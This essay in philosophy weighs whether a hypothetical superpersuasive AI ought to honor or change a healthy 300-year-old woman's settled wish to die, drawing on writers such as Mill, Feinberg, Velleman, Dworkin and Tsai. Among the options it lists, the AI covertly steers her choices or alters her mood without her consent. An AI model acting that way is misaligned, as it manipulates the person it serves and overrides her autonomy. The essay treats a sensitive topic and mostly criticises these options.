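# Changing a person's wish to die through AI persuasion or therapy instead of honoring it

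## The question and the terms it needs

Whether to change a person's wish to die or honor it is an old question in medical ethics and the philosophy of suicide. Doctors, relatives and courts have always faced it knowing that the person would eventually die anyway, and that trying to change their mind might well fail. If aging were cured, old age would no longer end that person's life. A sufficiently persuasive artificial intelligence (AI) would almost always succeed in changing their mind, and an AI that could direct treatment might also lift the mood behind the wish. The question is then whether using such power on a person who wants to die respects or violates their autonomy.

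In a hypothetical case, a 300-year-old woman lives in a world where medicine has cured aging and the diseases that kill people now. She is healthy, can understand and weigh her choices, and has no diagnosed depression. She has wanted to die for ten years, and she tells an AI so. This AI is a superpersuader, meaning that it can bring almost anyone to almost any view, and it could almost certainly change her mind. This ability is an assumption of the case; how close present systems come to it is an empirical question. Her reasons are unspecified for now because the right response may depend on them.

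Anyone reading this who is in distress or thinking of ending their life should contact a local crisis line, or the emergency services if the danger is immediate.

### What the AI could do

The AI's options, from the least intrusive to the most, are these:

1. Honor the wish. The AI lets her die as she chooses, or at least does not stand in her way.
2. Inform her and wait. It tells her things she may not know, for instance how often such wishes fade, and asks her to let some time pass.
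3. Argue with her openly. It tells her that it wants her to live and gives its reasons, which she can examine and answer.
4. Treat her mood with her consent. The means could be drugs, stimulation of the brain or anything else that does not work by giving reasons. She knows what the treatment is for and agrees to it.
5. Influence her covertly. It chooses what she reads, whom she meets and how each conversation goes, so that the wish fades and she never notices that anything worked on it.
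6. Alter her mood without her consent.

Szmukler and Appelbaum ranked the pressures that clinicians put on patients to accept treatment, from persuasion through interpersonal leverage, inducements and threats to compulsory treatment, according to the review *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*. In their scheme, persuasion means rational argument, according to *Voluntary in quotation marks*, a study of psychological pressure in mental healthcare. Interpersonal leverage means showing warmth or disappointment depending on what the patient does, and an inducement is a conditional offer.

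That ladder has no separate rung for covert influence. Threats and offers work only if the patient knows about them, but a superpersuader could influence her without her knowledge. A patient whom an AI had steered skillfully enough might feel entirely free, so her own sense of freedom would be a poor safeguard. According to *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, the degree of coercion patients feel does not necessarily match the degree they are under.

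### Autonomy, capacity and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy usually have two parts. Competence is the ability to reason and to control what one does. Authenticity is the property a desire has when it belongs to the person and is not alien or implanted, though philosophers disagree about what gives a desire that property. People can be autonomous in general and lack autonomy in one part of their lives. An addicted smoker may run her job and her money as she sees fit and still be unable to stop smoking. So the woman of 300 could be in charge of nearly everything she does, and we could still reasonably ask whether this one wish is hers.

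Decision-making capacity is narrower. It is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice, and it is what hospitals and courts test. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an adult is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to do so. Under Section 3, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Being unable to do one of these counts as a lack of capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

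Capacity is specific to a particular decision at a particular time. A patient whom medication makes drowsy may be unable to decide about an operation at noon but able to at four, when the dose has worn off. A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself determine whether someone has capacity. Clinicians look at how a person reaches a decision and try to set aside their own view of the result, so choosing death is not in itself a sign of incapacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a long-term dialysis patient, with no prospect of a transplant, who accepts death because she finds her existence unbearable. Her choice is intelligible, even though most patients in her position choose otherwise.

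Some theorists would still require more ability of the woman of 300 before accepting her decision. They think the level of ability a person needs should rise with the seriousness of a possible mistake, and a mistaken death is about as serious as a mistake can be. Their opponents answer that higher stakes don't change a person's abilities. Clinicians and lawyers built the test of capacity largely from practice, with little help from philosophical theory, and it remains an open question whether a decision that passes the test is autonomous. The woman has capacity by stipulation, but whether her wish to die is autonomous is left open, and much of the argument about her depends on it.

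Paternalism is interfering with a person for their own good without their consent. It is soft if the person's choice is not fully voluntary and hard if it is. Dragging a drunk friend out of a tattoo parlor is soft paternalism, because the friend is too drunk to make a fully voluntary choice. Legally requiring a sober, well-informed motorcyclist to wear a helmet is hard paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes soft paternalism as the view that interference is permitted only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows the facts, and must stop if both are true.

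On the same definition, an act can be paternalistic even if the person does not object to it or know about it, as long as they have not consented. Lying to someone clearly interferes with their autonomy. Covertly influencing the woman would therefore be paternalism even if she never found out and went on to enjoy the next century, while giving her a mood treatment she had agreed to would not be.

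### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving them true and relevant reasons that they can assess. For example, a neighbor uses rational persuasion when they tell a buyer that the house floods every winter and show them photographs. Manipulation works by tricking people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgment, and theories differ on which of these matters most. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail, none of which involve force and several of which don't involve lying.

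True statements can raise the problem too. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. The surgeon has to choose one wording or the other, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is manipulative to pick the one that leads to the decision the surgeon thinks best. An AI arguing honestly with the 300-year-old woman would face that choice throughout, and it would know far better than any surgeon how each wording would affect her.

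Mood treatment fits neither description neatly. Treating someone with a drug does not involve giving them reasons, so it is not persuasion. But nobody has tricked or pressured a patient who understood the drug and asked for it.

### Crisis, illness and the settled wish

A wish to die can be a passing thought, an emergency or a decision that someone has lived with for years. What others may do about it depends heavily on which it is.

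In an acute crisis, the wish to die is sudden and usually mixed with a wish to live. The impulse often passes without any help, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, and many people in this state hope that somebody will intervene. Almost every position in the literature allows others to step in, at least for a while, because nobody can tell in the moment whether the person is confused or has made a considered choice. Death is irreversible, while a person who turns out to have thought the matter through has lost only a little time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism also suggests that, since we all know we are liable to depression, we would all agree beforehand to a short intervention to find out whether depression was causing the wish and to try to cure it.

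Other wishes to die involve illness, which either distorts the person's judgment or gives them a reason to die. Depression is the usual example of distortion. The philosopher Richard Brandt observed that it leads people to misjudge probabilities and to focus on present suffering over possible future goods. Some studies have found symptoms of depression in more than 90 percent of suicidal people, but most people with depression never attempt suicide, and a depressed person may still have capacity. The dialysis patient's illness, by contrast, is her reason to die, and her judgment may be sound.

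A settled wish is one that a person with capacity has held for a long time and stands by on reflection, so duration alone is not enough. Researchers call a wish to die persistent once it has lasted a year, but *Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026) points out that this label refers to the wish's length, not its strength. For *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, Hartog, Zomers and colleagues (2020) surveyed people aged 55 and over in the Netherlands and identified those with a persistent wish but no severe illness. Almost half of that group also said they currently found life worthwhile. Ten years is good evidence that the woman's wish is settled, but an AI would still have to ask her what she thinks of the wish.

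The case stipulates that she has no diagnosed depression, which assumes that a diagnosis needs some evidence besides her wish to die. Some critics argue that the mental health professions have come to treat suicidal behavior as itself a sign of disorder. If the wish alone were enough for a diagnosis, she would be ill by definition and the case could not arise.

### What remains when aging and disease are gone

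Laws that allow assisted dying generally require an illness. Dutch doctors, for example, may grant a request only if it meets six criteria. One is that the patient is suffering unbearably, and the suffering must come mainly from a medical condition, physical or mental. This excludes older people who are not severely ill but are "tired of life" or regard their lives as "completed". In 2016 a committee appointed by the Dutch government advised against changing the law for them. But in a survey cited by Hartog and colleagues, 51 percent of Dutch citizens favored letting the oldest old have a doctor's help to die at their own request.

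The 300-year-old woman fits such a law even less well. She is not ill or frail, and she has no approaching death for a doctor to hasten. She could still have four kinds of reason for wanting to die.

She may be weary and no longer find anything she wants in life. She may be grieving, since a cure for aging does not prevent accidents or bring back people who died before it came. Or she may feel that her life is complete. *Short Essays on Life and Death*, which defends the right to choose one's own lifespan, speculates that people whom medicine has protected from senility would choose to die when they had finished all their projects. She may also have a principled reason, such as a belief that a life ought to end or that the old should make room.

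People today give similar reasons, though usually mixed with others. An 83-year-old man in *Divergent Views and Experiences Regarding ‘Completed Life’ and Euthanasia in the Netherlands* said that his children were all managing and did not need him anymore, then added that he was only getting in their way. That sounds more like feeling he was a burden than feeling his life was complete. According to the review *Older Adults Who Experience Their Lives to Be Completed*, the terms "completed life", "tiredness of life" and "life fatigue" have no agreed definitions.

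The living people most similar to the woman of 300 are also not very similar to her. Among 21,294 respondents, Hartog and colleagues found 267 (1.25 percent) with a persistent wish to die and no severe illness. Those 267 still reported considerable health problems, and only 36 of them described an active wish to end their lives. Evidence from such people is relevant to the woman's case, but nobody has studied a person who wants to die after two centuries of perfect health.

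The loss of the usual grounds can strengthen or weaken her case. io9's *Why You Should Fight For Your Right to Die*, written by a supporter of radical life extension, treats the right to die as more important once lives become extremely long. Someone who will never die of old age, and whom others will not allow to die, may have to keep living with no end in view. But the woman would give up centuries of health, far more than the weeks or months a terminally ill patient gives up by dying early. She would also lose almost nothing by waiting a year.

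### Where agreement ends

In an acute crisis, most people would accept even the more forceful measures for a short time. In the case of the woman of 300, hardly anyone would object if the AI told her facts and asked her to wait, or if she received a mood treatment that she understands and wants. Very few would defend altering her mood without her consent, because a finding that a patient has capacity is meant to let her refuse treatment. People would object nearly as strongly to covert influence, because it takes the decision away from her without giving her the chance to say no. Only someone who puts her survival above almost everything else is likely to defend it.

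Honoring the wish is the least intrusive response, but it is controversial. *Short Essays on Life and Death* proposes a principle it calls amortality, under which governments should be neutral between people who choose to die, people who choose a fixed lifespan and people who intend to live indefinitely. On this view, people should be protected from living against their will as much as from dying against it. Thomas Szasz, a critic of coercive suicide prevention, held that everyone has a right against interference with their suicide. Most other positions permit interference in at least some cases, and many people who would honor a dying patient's wish to die would hesitate to honor a healthy person's.

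The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide treats pleading with someone, trying to convince them that life is worth living and recommending counseling as unproblematic, because these affect a person's plans only by engaging her ability to reason. Medication, deception and physical restraint, by contrast, need a justification. But ordinary people who plead or recommend counseling often fail, and a listener who stays unconvinced keeps her decision. With the superpersuader, the result would be close to certain before the conversation began, even if all its reasons were true and the woman weighed every one. Some will reply that good reasons ought to convince people, and that an AI which never fails to find them has done her no wrong. Others will think that an argument she had almost no chance of resisting is closer to covert influence. The same doubt applies to her consent to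 treatment, since an AI able to talk her out of dying could as easily have talked her into the treatment.

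## The case for changing the wish

People who would change the woman's wish disagree about how far the AI may go, but they all think her wish to die does not settle what someone who cares about her should do. They would say an AI had failed her if it let her die when it could have helped her live for centuries and be glad she did.

### Wanting relief

Clinicians often report that death is not quite what their suicidal patients want. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She says that in a crisis, thoughts spiral and attention narrows to a single way out, so people can hardly remember having coped before. In her account, they "desperately want relief" more than they want to die, and they don't realize that they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a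 few days, or even a few hours.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide, there seem to be no compelling examples of people who ended their lives without some further aim, such as escaping pain, protesting or protecting someone. If death is a means, another means to the same end may serve the person just as well. Someone locked out of her house may ask a locksmith to break down the door, but she won't feel overruled if he picks the lock instead. On this view, lifting the mood behind a wish to die gives the person what she wanted death to achieve.

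Whiteside is talking about crises, and she asks little of chatbots. She thinks a chatbot should keep reminding the person that it is a machine, help them through the next ten minutes, and connect them to a crisis line or someone they trust. She wants chatbots to act less like therapists, which is far from wanting an AI to try to change the mind of a woman who has wished to die for ten years.

Some evidence suggests that the argument also applies outside a crisis. *Rational Suicide, Euthanasia, and the Very Old* (Wand, Peisah and colleagues, 2016) describes two Australians in their late eighties who had attempted suicide and would have preferred euthanasia had it been legal. Neither had major depression. Mr. B, a widower with a drinking problem and some cognitive impairment, had lost his driver's license and felt useless without it. He had refused to live in a care home because he feared becoming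 as dependent as his mother had been. After a series of talks with staff and family, he chose a home near his son and began to look forward to being part of his grandchildren's lives. Mrs. C was in chronic pain and could no longer look after her frail husband. New drugs eased the pain a little, but she declined psychiatric follow-up.

Mr. B's case better supports changing the wish. Company and a practical plan made the difference, and he took part in the decision. But his impaired memory and planning make him a poor model for someone with full capacity, and the account stops at his decision to move. Wand and colleagues also accept that a wish to die may remain after clinicians have treated everything they can.

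The case for changing the 300-year-old woman's wish depends largely on her reasons. If she is weary or grieving, the AI can ask whether she would still want to die if that feeling lifted. If she says no, she wants relief, and it would be strange not to offer it. If she says that her life is complete, or that the old should make room, there may be nothing to relieve.

If we insist that some unnoticed suffering must lie behind those reasons too, then nothing she said could count as evidence against the theory. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, criticized similar reasoning in Brian Clark's play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?* Ken Harrison, a sculptor paralyzed from the neck down in an accident, asks after six months of thought to leave the hospital, knowing that he will die without its care. His doctor refuses to believe that such a quick-witted man would calmly choose to die, and concludes that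 he must be unbalanced. Feinberg calls this a Catch-22. The doctor rejects the request because it is a request to die, so no evidence about how Harrison reasons could change the decision.

### The unsafe bridge

Soft paternalists defend intervention on different grounds, arguing that a person may not be choosing what they seem to be choosing. The standard example comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill otherwise opposes interfering with adults for their own good. A man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks the officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river."

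Mill kept the exception narrow. If harm is possible but not certain, he would have the officer warn the man and then let him decide, using force only if the man is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A person in an acute crisis fits that last description well. The woman of 300 does not, and she knows she is choosing to die, but she could still be mistaken about what she would be giving up.

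Feinberg turned the example into a general method. Like the theorists who would test capacity more strictly when more is at stake, he sets a higher standard of voluntariness for graver choices. He gives two rules of thumb:

- The riskier the choice, the more voluntary it must be.
- The harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be.

A bystander may tell a man that he has mistaken cherry jam for strawberry, but has no business stopping him from spreading it on his toast. If the man is about to season his eggs with poison, the bystander must stop him and find out whether he knows it is poison.

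These rules can conflict. An old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness may lose little by dying, so Feinberg would accept a somewhat less voluntary choice from them, though he would still require a minimum because death is irreversible. For a healthy woman with centuries ahead of her, both rules support a very strict standard. A cure for aging would therefore make soft paternalists more demanding about wishes to die than they are now.

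Feinberg's discussion of addictive drugs suggests how that standard might be met. A would-be user may know the risk as a fact without fully appreciating it, and Feinberg thinks talking to people with advanced addictions might help. If he does fully appreciate the danger and still wants the drug, his choice is voluntary. The AI might likewise introduce the woman to people who were weary at 300 and were glad at 350 that they had stayed alive. It might also tell her about treatments she has never heard of. For Feinberg, someone who takes a dangerous route without knowing of a safer one to the same goal has not fully chosen the danger. This strengthens the argument from relief, because a woman who wants relief and believes that only death can bring it has made a factual mistake.

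Feinberg also argues that others may not demand more proof from her merely because they think her goal is not worth dying for, since that would put their values in place of hers. He does not presume that a wish to die is involuntary, because people's reasons for suicide vary too much. He would investigate only because the stakes are high. In the play, an independent psychiatrist testifies that Harrison has reasoned well but made the wrong decision. Feinberg thinks Harrison should get his way. If the woman passes a similar inquiry, soft paternalism gives nobody grounds to keep interfering.

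Mill also doubted people's judgment when they make irreversible choices. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (1972) quotes a passage from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* about people who decide "irrevocably now" what will be best for them in the distant future. Mill thought we should trust people's judgment of their own interests when it rests on experience, especially present experience, but these people are judging before they have the relevant experience. The woman has no experience of her next 500 years. That would also be true if she chose to live, but she could reconsider that choice next year.

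Mill's view that slavery contracts should not be enforced also lends some support to changing the wish, though less than it first appears to. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his future liberty in a single act, and so does a person who dies. But the slave may live to regret his choice, whereas a person who has died cannot.

### What friends and therapists already do

Friends and therapists already try to talk people out of dying. A friend will argue, visit, bring food and mention the people who would miss them. Therapists do this in a more disciplined way. Even Mill considered advice, instruction and persuasion proper responses to conduct that concerns only the person engaging in it. Many people who get through such a period are grateful, although by then their wish has changed. People don't think better of a friend for failing to persuade, so it is hard to see why succeeding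 more often would be wrong.

This seems right to me as a defense of trying, but the parallel is weaker as an account of what success would show. A friend's bad arguments tend to fail, so if the woman changed her mind after talking to a friend, that would be some evidence that the friend's reasons were good ones for her. A superpersuader could change her mind with good reasons or bad ones, and we couldn't tell from her agreement which it had used.

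The persuader's motives matter as well. Mill was less certain about people who make a living from their advice, such as the keepers of gambling houses, and left open whether society may restrain them. A company that charged the woman for its AI would earn money from every century she stayed alive. This would not make the AI's reasons false, but she would be entitled to know about the company's financial interest.

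### Velleman's objection to a right to die

When a wish to die is informed and fully voluntary, these arguments justify no more opposition than telling the person one's opinion. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) that even such a wish does not always entitle someone to end their life.

Velleman begins by splitting the usual case for a right to die into two principles. He accepts the first, that we should generally defer to people about what is good for them. A person is usually the best judge of whether her life is worth living for her, and respecting her autonomy may mean deferring to her even when she is wrong. He rejects the second, that people may end their lives because living no longer benefits them. So the AI could accept the woman's judgment that her life is no longer worth living for her and still deny that this gives her a right to end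 it.

Velleman bases this on a distinction between what is good for a person and the value of the person herself. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he holds that something is good for her if it would be rational to want it out of concern for her. Her pleasures and pains therefore matter only because she matters. Velleman concludes that her own value cannot be weighed against them, just as a tool's usefulness cannot outweigh the purpose that makes it useful. In his view, someone who dies only to gain a benefit or avoid a harm treats herself as one more good to trade, and selling oneself into slavery is wrong for the same reason, even at an excellent price. He grants the woman special authority about her own good, but holds that her opinion of her value as a person counts no more than anyone else's.

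Velleman came to this view partly through experience. He was starting a year of chemotherapy when he heard another philosopher, cigarette in hand, defend his right to choose between smoking and merely surviving. Velleman felt personally insulted, because if enough pleasure could make up for that man's death, it could make up for Velleman's too.

He allows exceptions when pain becomes so overwhelming that a person can no longer pursue anything except relief. Their capacity to reason and choose is then already failing, and helping them die may be a way of respecting what they were, much as an honor guard destroys a tattered flag. The healthy woman of 300 is nowhere near that condition. But his objection is to ending one's life for one's own benefit. It applies if she is weary and life no longer gives her enough, though it is much less clear that it applies if she wants to make room for others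 or believes that a life should have an end.

I think the weakest step is the claim that dying because one has had enough denies one's own worth. The woman might think highly of herself, look back on three good centuries and not want a fourth. It also sounds odd to say that we want her, for her own sake, to live through centuries she will find empty. Velleman would answer that we owe her respect as well as concern for her welfare. But he admits that respecting people does not always mean keeping them in existence, so he needs a further reason why respect should require her to go on living.

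Even if Velleman's argument succeeds, it permits little interference. He does not snatch cigarettes out of people's mouths, and he is not sure he would use force to prevent a suicide merely because it was immoral, but he does think it wrong to help. An AI that followed him would refuse to assist the woman and might try to convince her that she matters apart from what she gets out of life. Lifting her mood would not correct the mistake he thinks she is making.

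In an earlier essay, *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman argues instead that merely having an option can harm people, even assuming for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly. A night cashier who can't open the safe is in less danger because robbers have no reason to threaten him. Similarly, once a sick person may choose death, she no longer stays alive by default, and others can hold her responsible for living and expect her to justify it. Given her new situation, she may even be right to choose death and still be worse off than if nobody had offered it.

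That worry could grow in a world without aging, where people of 300 who depended on others might feel each year that they had to explain why they were still alive. This is a good reason for an AI not to bring up death with people who haven't mentioned it, but a poor one for changing the mind of a woman who raised the subject herself. Velleman accepts that some people are morally entitled to help in dying.

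### The arithmetic of waiting

Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, borrows a further argument from investment analysis, one that needs no theory of a person's worth. A firm that can permanently close a factory should sometimes keep it open at an expected loss, because prices may recover and it can always close the factory later. Burri applies this to a patient with an incurable disease that will probably bring years of severe pain, though a few patients have only mild symptoms. Comparing her average future with death today gives the wrong answer, because it ignores that she can wait to see how severe her symptoms become. Staying alive can therefore be in her interest even if her prospects look poor.

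With aging gone, the numbers become extreme. Suppose that a year's delay costs the woman one unwanted year if she does not change her mind, and brings 500 wanted years if she does. Call the chance of a change during that year *p*. The expected gain is 500 × *p* and the expected cost is 1 × (1 − *p*). Delay pays when the first is larger, which happens whenever *p* is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2 percent. Changing the assumptions moves that threshold less than one might expect:

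| Assumption | Delay pays if the chance of a change of mind exceeds |
|---|---|
| One unwanted year against 500 wanted years | 0.2% (1 in 501) |
| Each wanted year counts for only half | 0.4% (1 in 251) |
| The unwanted year is ten times as bad as a wanted year is good | 2% (1 in 51) |
| A dying patient with six months left waits one month | 17% (1 in 6) |

The last row shows that the argument is much weaker for the people whom assisted dying laws usually cover, because they have little time to gain. For the woman, almost any real chance that she would change her mind would justify a year's wait.

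It would also justify the year after that. An ordinary person has fewer years left after each delay, so the next one offers less, but the woman will have just as much to gain next year as she has now. Suppose her chance of changing her mind is 0.3 percent every year. Delay is then worthwhile every year, yet there is a 74 percent chance that she still wants to die after a century, and the change would take more than 300 years on average. Her steadiness is evidence that she won't change her mind, but that evidence builds slowly. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of something that has not yet happened. After *n* years without a change of mind, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in *n* + 2. After ten years, the woman's chance is 1 in 12. It would not fall below 1 in 501 until she had wanted to die for 500 years.

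The average gain does exceed the average loss, but the calculation gives no weight to whose decision it is. She could be right about herself every year and still never have her decision followed.

Another difficulty is that she would want the 500 years only after her mind had changed. In the play, Harrison grants that he might one day be proud of turning the pages of a book with some clever device, and agree that it had been worth waiting, but he says he doesn't want to become happy in that way. Feinberg sides with him, arguing that the future self does not exist yet and only the present one has the right to decide. On his view, the later years might well be happy, but that would not entitle anyone to overrule her now. Counting those years at half their value barely changes the threshold, so the disagreement is about whether they count against her present decision at all. Those who think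 they do can say that a year is good if the person living it is glad of it, whatever she wanted earlier.

The sum also supports waiting better than it supports persuading. In Burri's argument, waiting is valuable because it lets the person learn something and act on it. If the woman waits a year, she learns something about herself whether or not her wish fades. If a superpersuader works on her for a year, the wish will almost certainly go, whether it was a passing mood or her deepest conviction, and nobody will have learned which. Yet someone who looked only at *p* would have to prefer the persuader, since it raises the chance of a change to nearly 100 percent. They would have to approve of covert influence just as readily, because the sum doesn't include how the change comes about.

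Burri herself concludes that the value of waiting is a reason to make assisted dying available, because waiting is a good bet only if the person can still choose to die if things go badly. An AI that asked the woman to wait a year but intended to refuse her at the end of it would take away the option that made waiting reasonable.

### A limit on delay

The obvious reply to the objection about endless delay is to limit the delay. Feinberg supports a limit by discussing a real patient, a 59-year-old farmer with a spinal injury who had repeatedly needed a ventilator. While lucid, the farmer asked his doctors not to use one again, but when his oxygen fell and he became confused, he asked for it. Feinberg would give it to him, because the doctors can act differently next time if that decision is wrong, whereas they can't undo letting him die. Feinberg then imagines this happening repeatedly, with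 the patient more disappointed after each recovery. At some point, he argues, "one can err on the side of caution as well as recklessness". Once the patient understands his own pattern and asks his doctors to ignore his next plea for the ventilator, Feinberg would honor that request. He declines to set the number of rounds in advance.

The woman's case is easier in one respect, because she isn't wavering. A delay gives her time to hear what she hasn't heard, try a treatment if she wants one, and see whether the wish lasts. After that, a longer delay would reveal little and would overrule her. Any exact length will be somewhat arbitrary, as are the waiting periods in assisted dying laws, but a year's delay would do her little harm unless she is suffering badly during it.

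Supporters of changing the wish can also give up force and keep the rest of their view, because people can still care about someone they no longer have the right to restrain. A sister who has accepted that she can't stop the woman may still say she hopes the woman will live, and nobody would call that disrespectful. This is harder for the AI, because if it keeps arguing after the year is over, the woman will almost certainly give in, which would defeat the purpose of the one-year cap. It could tell her once that it would be glad if she lived, leave the offer of treatment open, and stop trying to convince her.

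## The case for honoring the wish without trying to change it

People who would honor the woman's wish object to the AI trying to change it at all, even with the one-year limit that those who favor trying can accept. They hold that the decision is hers because the life is hers, and that she does not have to defend it against anyone, least of all an AI that almost never loses an argument.

This view concerns settled wishes. In an acute crisis, most of the people who hold it would step in too.

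### Authority over one's own death

Suppose a law let anyone with decision-making capacity choose to die, but only after an extremely persuasive AI had done its best to change their mind. If the AI succeeded with 999 people in every 1,000, only ten out of 10,000 people with a settled wish to die would get what they had chosen. The law would work much like a ban, even though all 10,000 would formally have the right to die. The ten would be the people least responsive to argument, not necessarily those with the best reasons, and it would be odd to require someone to be stubborn before letting her run her own life.

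The numbers alone don't show that persuasion is wrong, though. Reconciliation between couples doesn't weaken the right to divorce, and if the other 9,990 people heard good reasons and agreed with them, it isn't obvious that they lost anything. Those who favor honoring the wish have to show that something is wrong with the persuasion itself.

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz objected to his profession's power over people who want to die. *Suicide Prohibition* (2011) describes how Western societies treated suicide as a sin, then as a crime and then as mental illness, which gave psychiatrists the authority that priests and judges once had. A psychiatrist who can classify a wish to die as a symptom can also detain the person who has it. Szasz opposed such detention even in a crisis, partly because he denied that mental illness is literally an illness. Few doctors share that view, but the woman's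 case doesn't depend on it, since she has capacity and no diagnosis. He also opposed physician-assisted suicide, because it makes doctors the judges of who may die. An AI that allowed the woman to die only after examining her would have much the same role as those doctors.

Szasz objected to force, but not to help that people seek out. A superpersuader would not need to lock anyone up, but in one respect it would have more power than a hospital. A patient can leave a hospital with her opinion intact and complain about her detention for years, whereas the woman would leave the conversation agreeing with the AI and so would not complain about what it had done.

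The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended people's authority over their deaths without assuming that they always know what is good for them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own considered judgment. He thought autonomy protects people's ability to live by their own sense of who they are, even when they choose badly, and that this includes how their lives end. A patient who has always been a fighter may want every possible treatment, while another may see the same treatment as a betrayal of how she has lived. Dworkin considered it a kind of tyranny to make someone die in a way that others approve of but that she thinks contradicts her life.

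Dworkin's argument for honoring the woman's wish is strongest if she believes that her life is complete or that the old should make room. She might enjoy all of the next 500 years and still feel that she had abandoned her convictions. The argument is weaker if she is merely weary, because weariness is largely a complaint about how life feels, and a treatment she agreed to might cure it. Dworkin's account also leaves her free to revise her convictions, but it is hard to say whether she is the one revising them when a superpersuader supplies the reasons.

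### Neutrality about how long people live

*Short Essays on Life and Death* argues for amortality, or official neutrality about how long people live, by analogy with free speech. A government protects opinions that most citizens dislike, and on this view it should also protect lifespans that most citizens would not choose. The writer personally favors living, and tells readers who fear running out of projects or joy that these are problems at any age and that the world holds more than anyone could exhaust. Under amortality, citizens may argue for living as warmly as they like while the state takes no side.

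It is unclear whether an AI would have the role of a friend or an institution. A friend who argues with the woman is one voice among many, but a system that talks to everyone and can determine what almost all of them decide is closer to an institution. If it has to be neutral, it must not campaign against her death. It also must not ask contented people to justify staying alive, which is the harm Velleman worried about.

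Because death is irreversible, even a neutral institution could insist on a delay and a careful assessment of capacity. But if the assessment continued until the woman said she no longer wanted to die, it would recreate Feinberg's Catch-22.

*Short Essays on Life and Death* concedes that unlimited respect for autonomy would stop anyone from protecting people who act on impulse or have dementia, and accepts that a society might limit the right to die for humanitarian reasons. It also raises the possibility that some old people who choose to die today would choose differently if society were better at helping them flourish. So a neutral institution would still have to make treatment and company available to anyone who wanted them.

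### Substituting one's judgment

In an influential account from 2000, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defined paternalism as substituting one's own judgment for another person's on a matter that is properly theirs to control, whether or not the motive is concern for their welfare. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, retells Shiffrin's example of a man who is asking a question at a talk when an excited colleague interrupts and puts his point more eloquently. She may care only about the quality of the discussion, but she has still taken over a question that was his to ask.

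On this account, the AI could be paternalistic even if it was not acting for the woman's good. Its owners might want to keep her as a customer, or a government might value her three centuries of experience. Either would be substituting its judgment for hers about her own death.

Shiffrin's account nevertheless seems to permit persuasion. In another of her examples, a man asks a friend for help with carpentry, and the friend thinks he relies on other people too much. It would be paternalistic for her to flatly refuse for that reason, but not to explain her reasons and convince him to do the job himself, because he would then be using his own judgment. By that standard, an AI that refused, for the woman's own good, to let her die would be paternalistic, but one that talked her out of dying would not.

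The honoring side can answer that the man was able to listen to his friend and still ask for help, whereas the woman would almost certainly give in. That answer is incomplete, because a student who follows a proof to the end can't reject its conclusion either, and her judgment is working perfectly. More importantly, a valid proof from true premises leads only to true conclusions, while a superpersuader could just as easily have convinced the woman that she was right to want to die. Her conclusion depends on which one the AI set out to produce, even though she did all the reasoning herself.

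### When giving reasons is paternalistic

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argued that offering people good reasons can be paternalistic. In his main example, which Galley quotes, Claire has just received offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she can weigh the decision properly and thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. She has a month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement data and accounts of how each profession treats women. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he is not open to changing his mind.

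According to Tsai, persuasion is paternalistic when it meets three conditions together:

1. The persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
2. The persuader conveys that distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be fully her own.

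*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) measures the wrong by the mistrust an act shows, whatever the actor feels, so an AI's act can show distrust even if the AI has no attitudes. We can judge this by what makes the AI start arguing. If it speaks up because the woman hasn't heard of a new treatment, it shows doubt only about her knowledge of that treatment. If it would argue with anyone who wanted to die, whatever their reasons and however long they had thought about it, then she could not have earned its trust by reasoning well. The woman has had ten years to think, whereas Claire's offers were new.

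An AI that argues openly easily meets the second condition, because it is telling her that it thinks she is wrong. Tsai accepts that tone matters, and that a persuader can soften the insult by hedging and by acknowledging that the decision is the other person's. But a superpersuader would be extremely good at sounding humble, so the woman could learn very little from a humble tone. Covert influence fails the second condition because it conveys nothing to her, yet it is clearly worse than open argument. Tsai's conditions explain how open persuasion can insult someone, but an act that fails to meet them can still be wrong.

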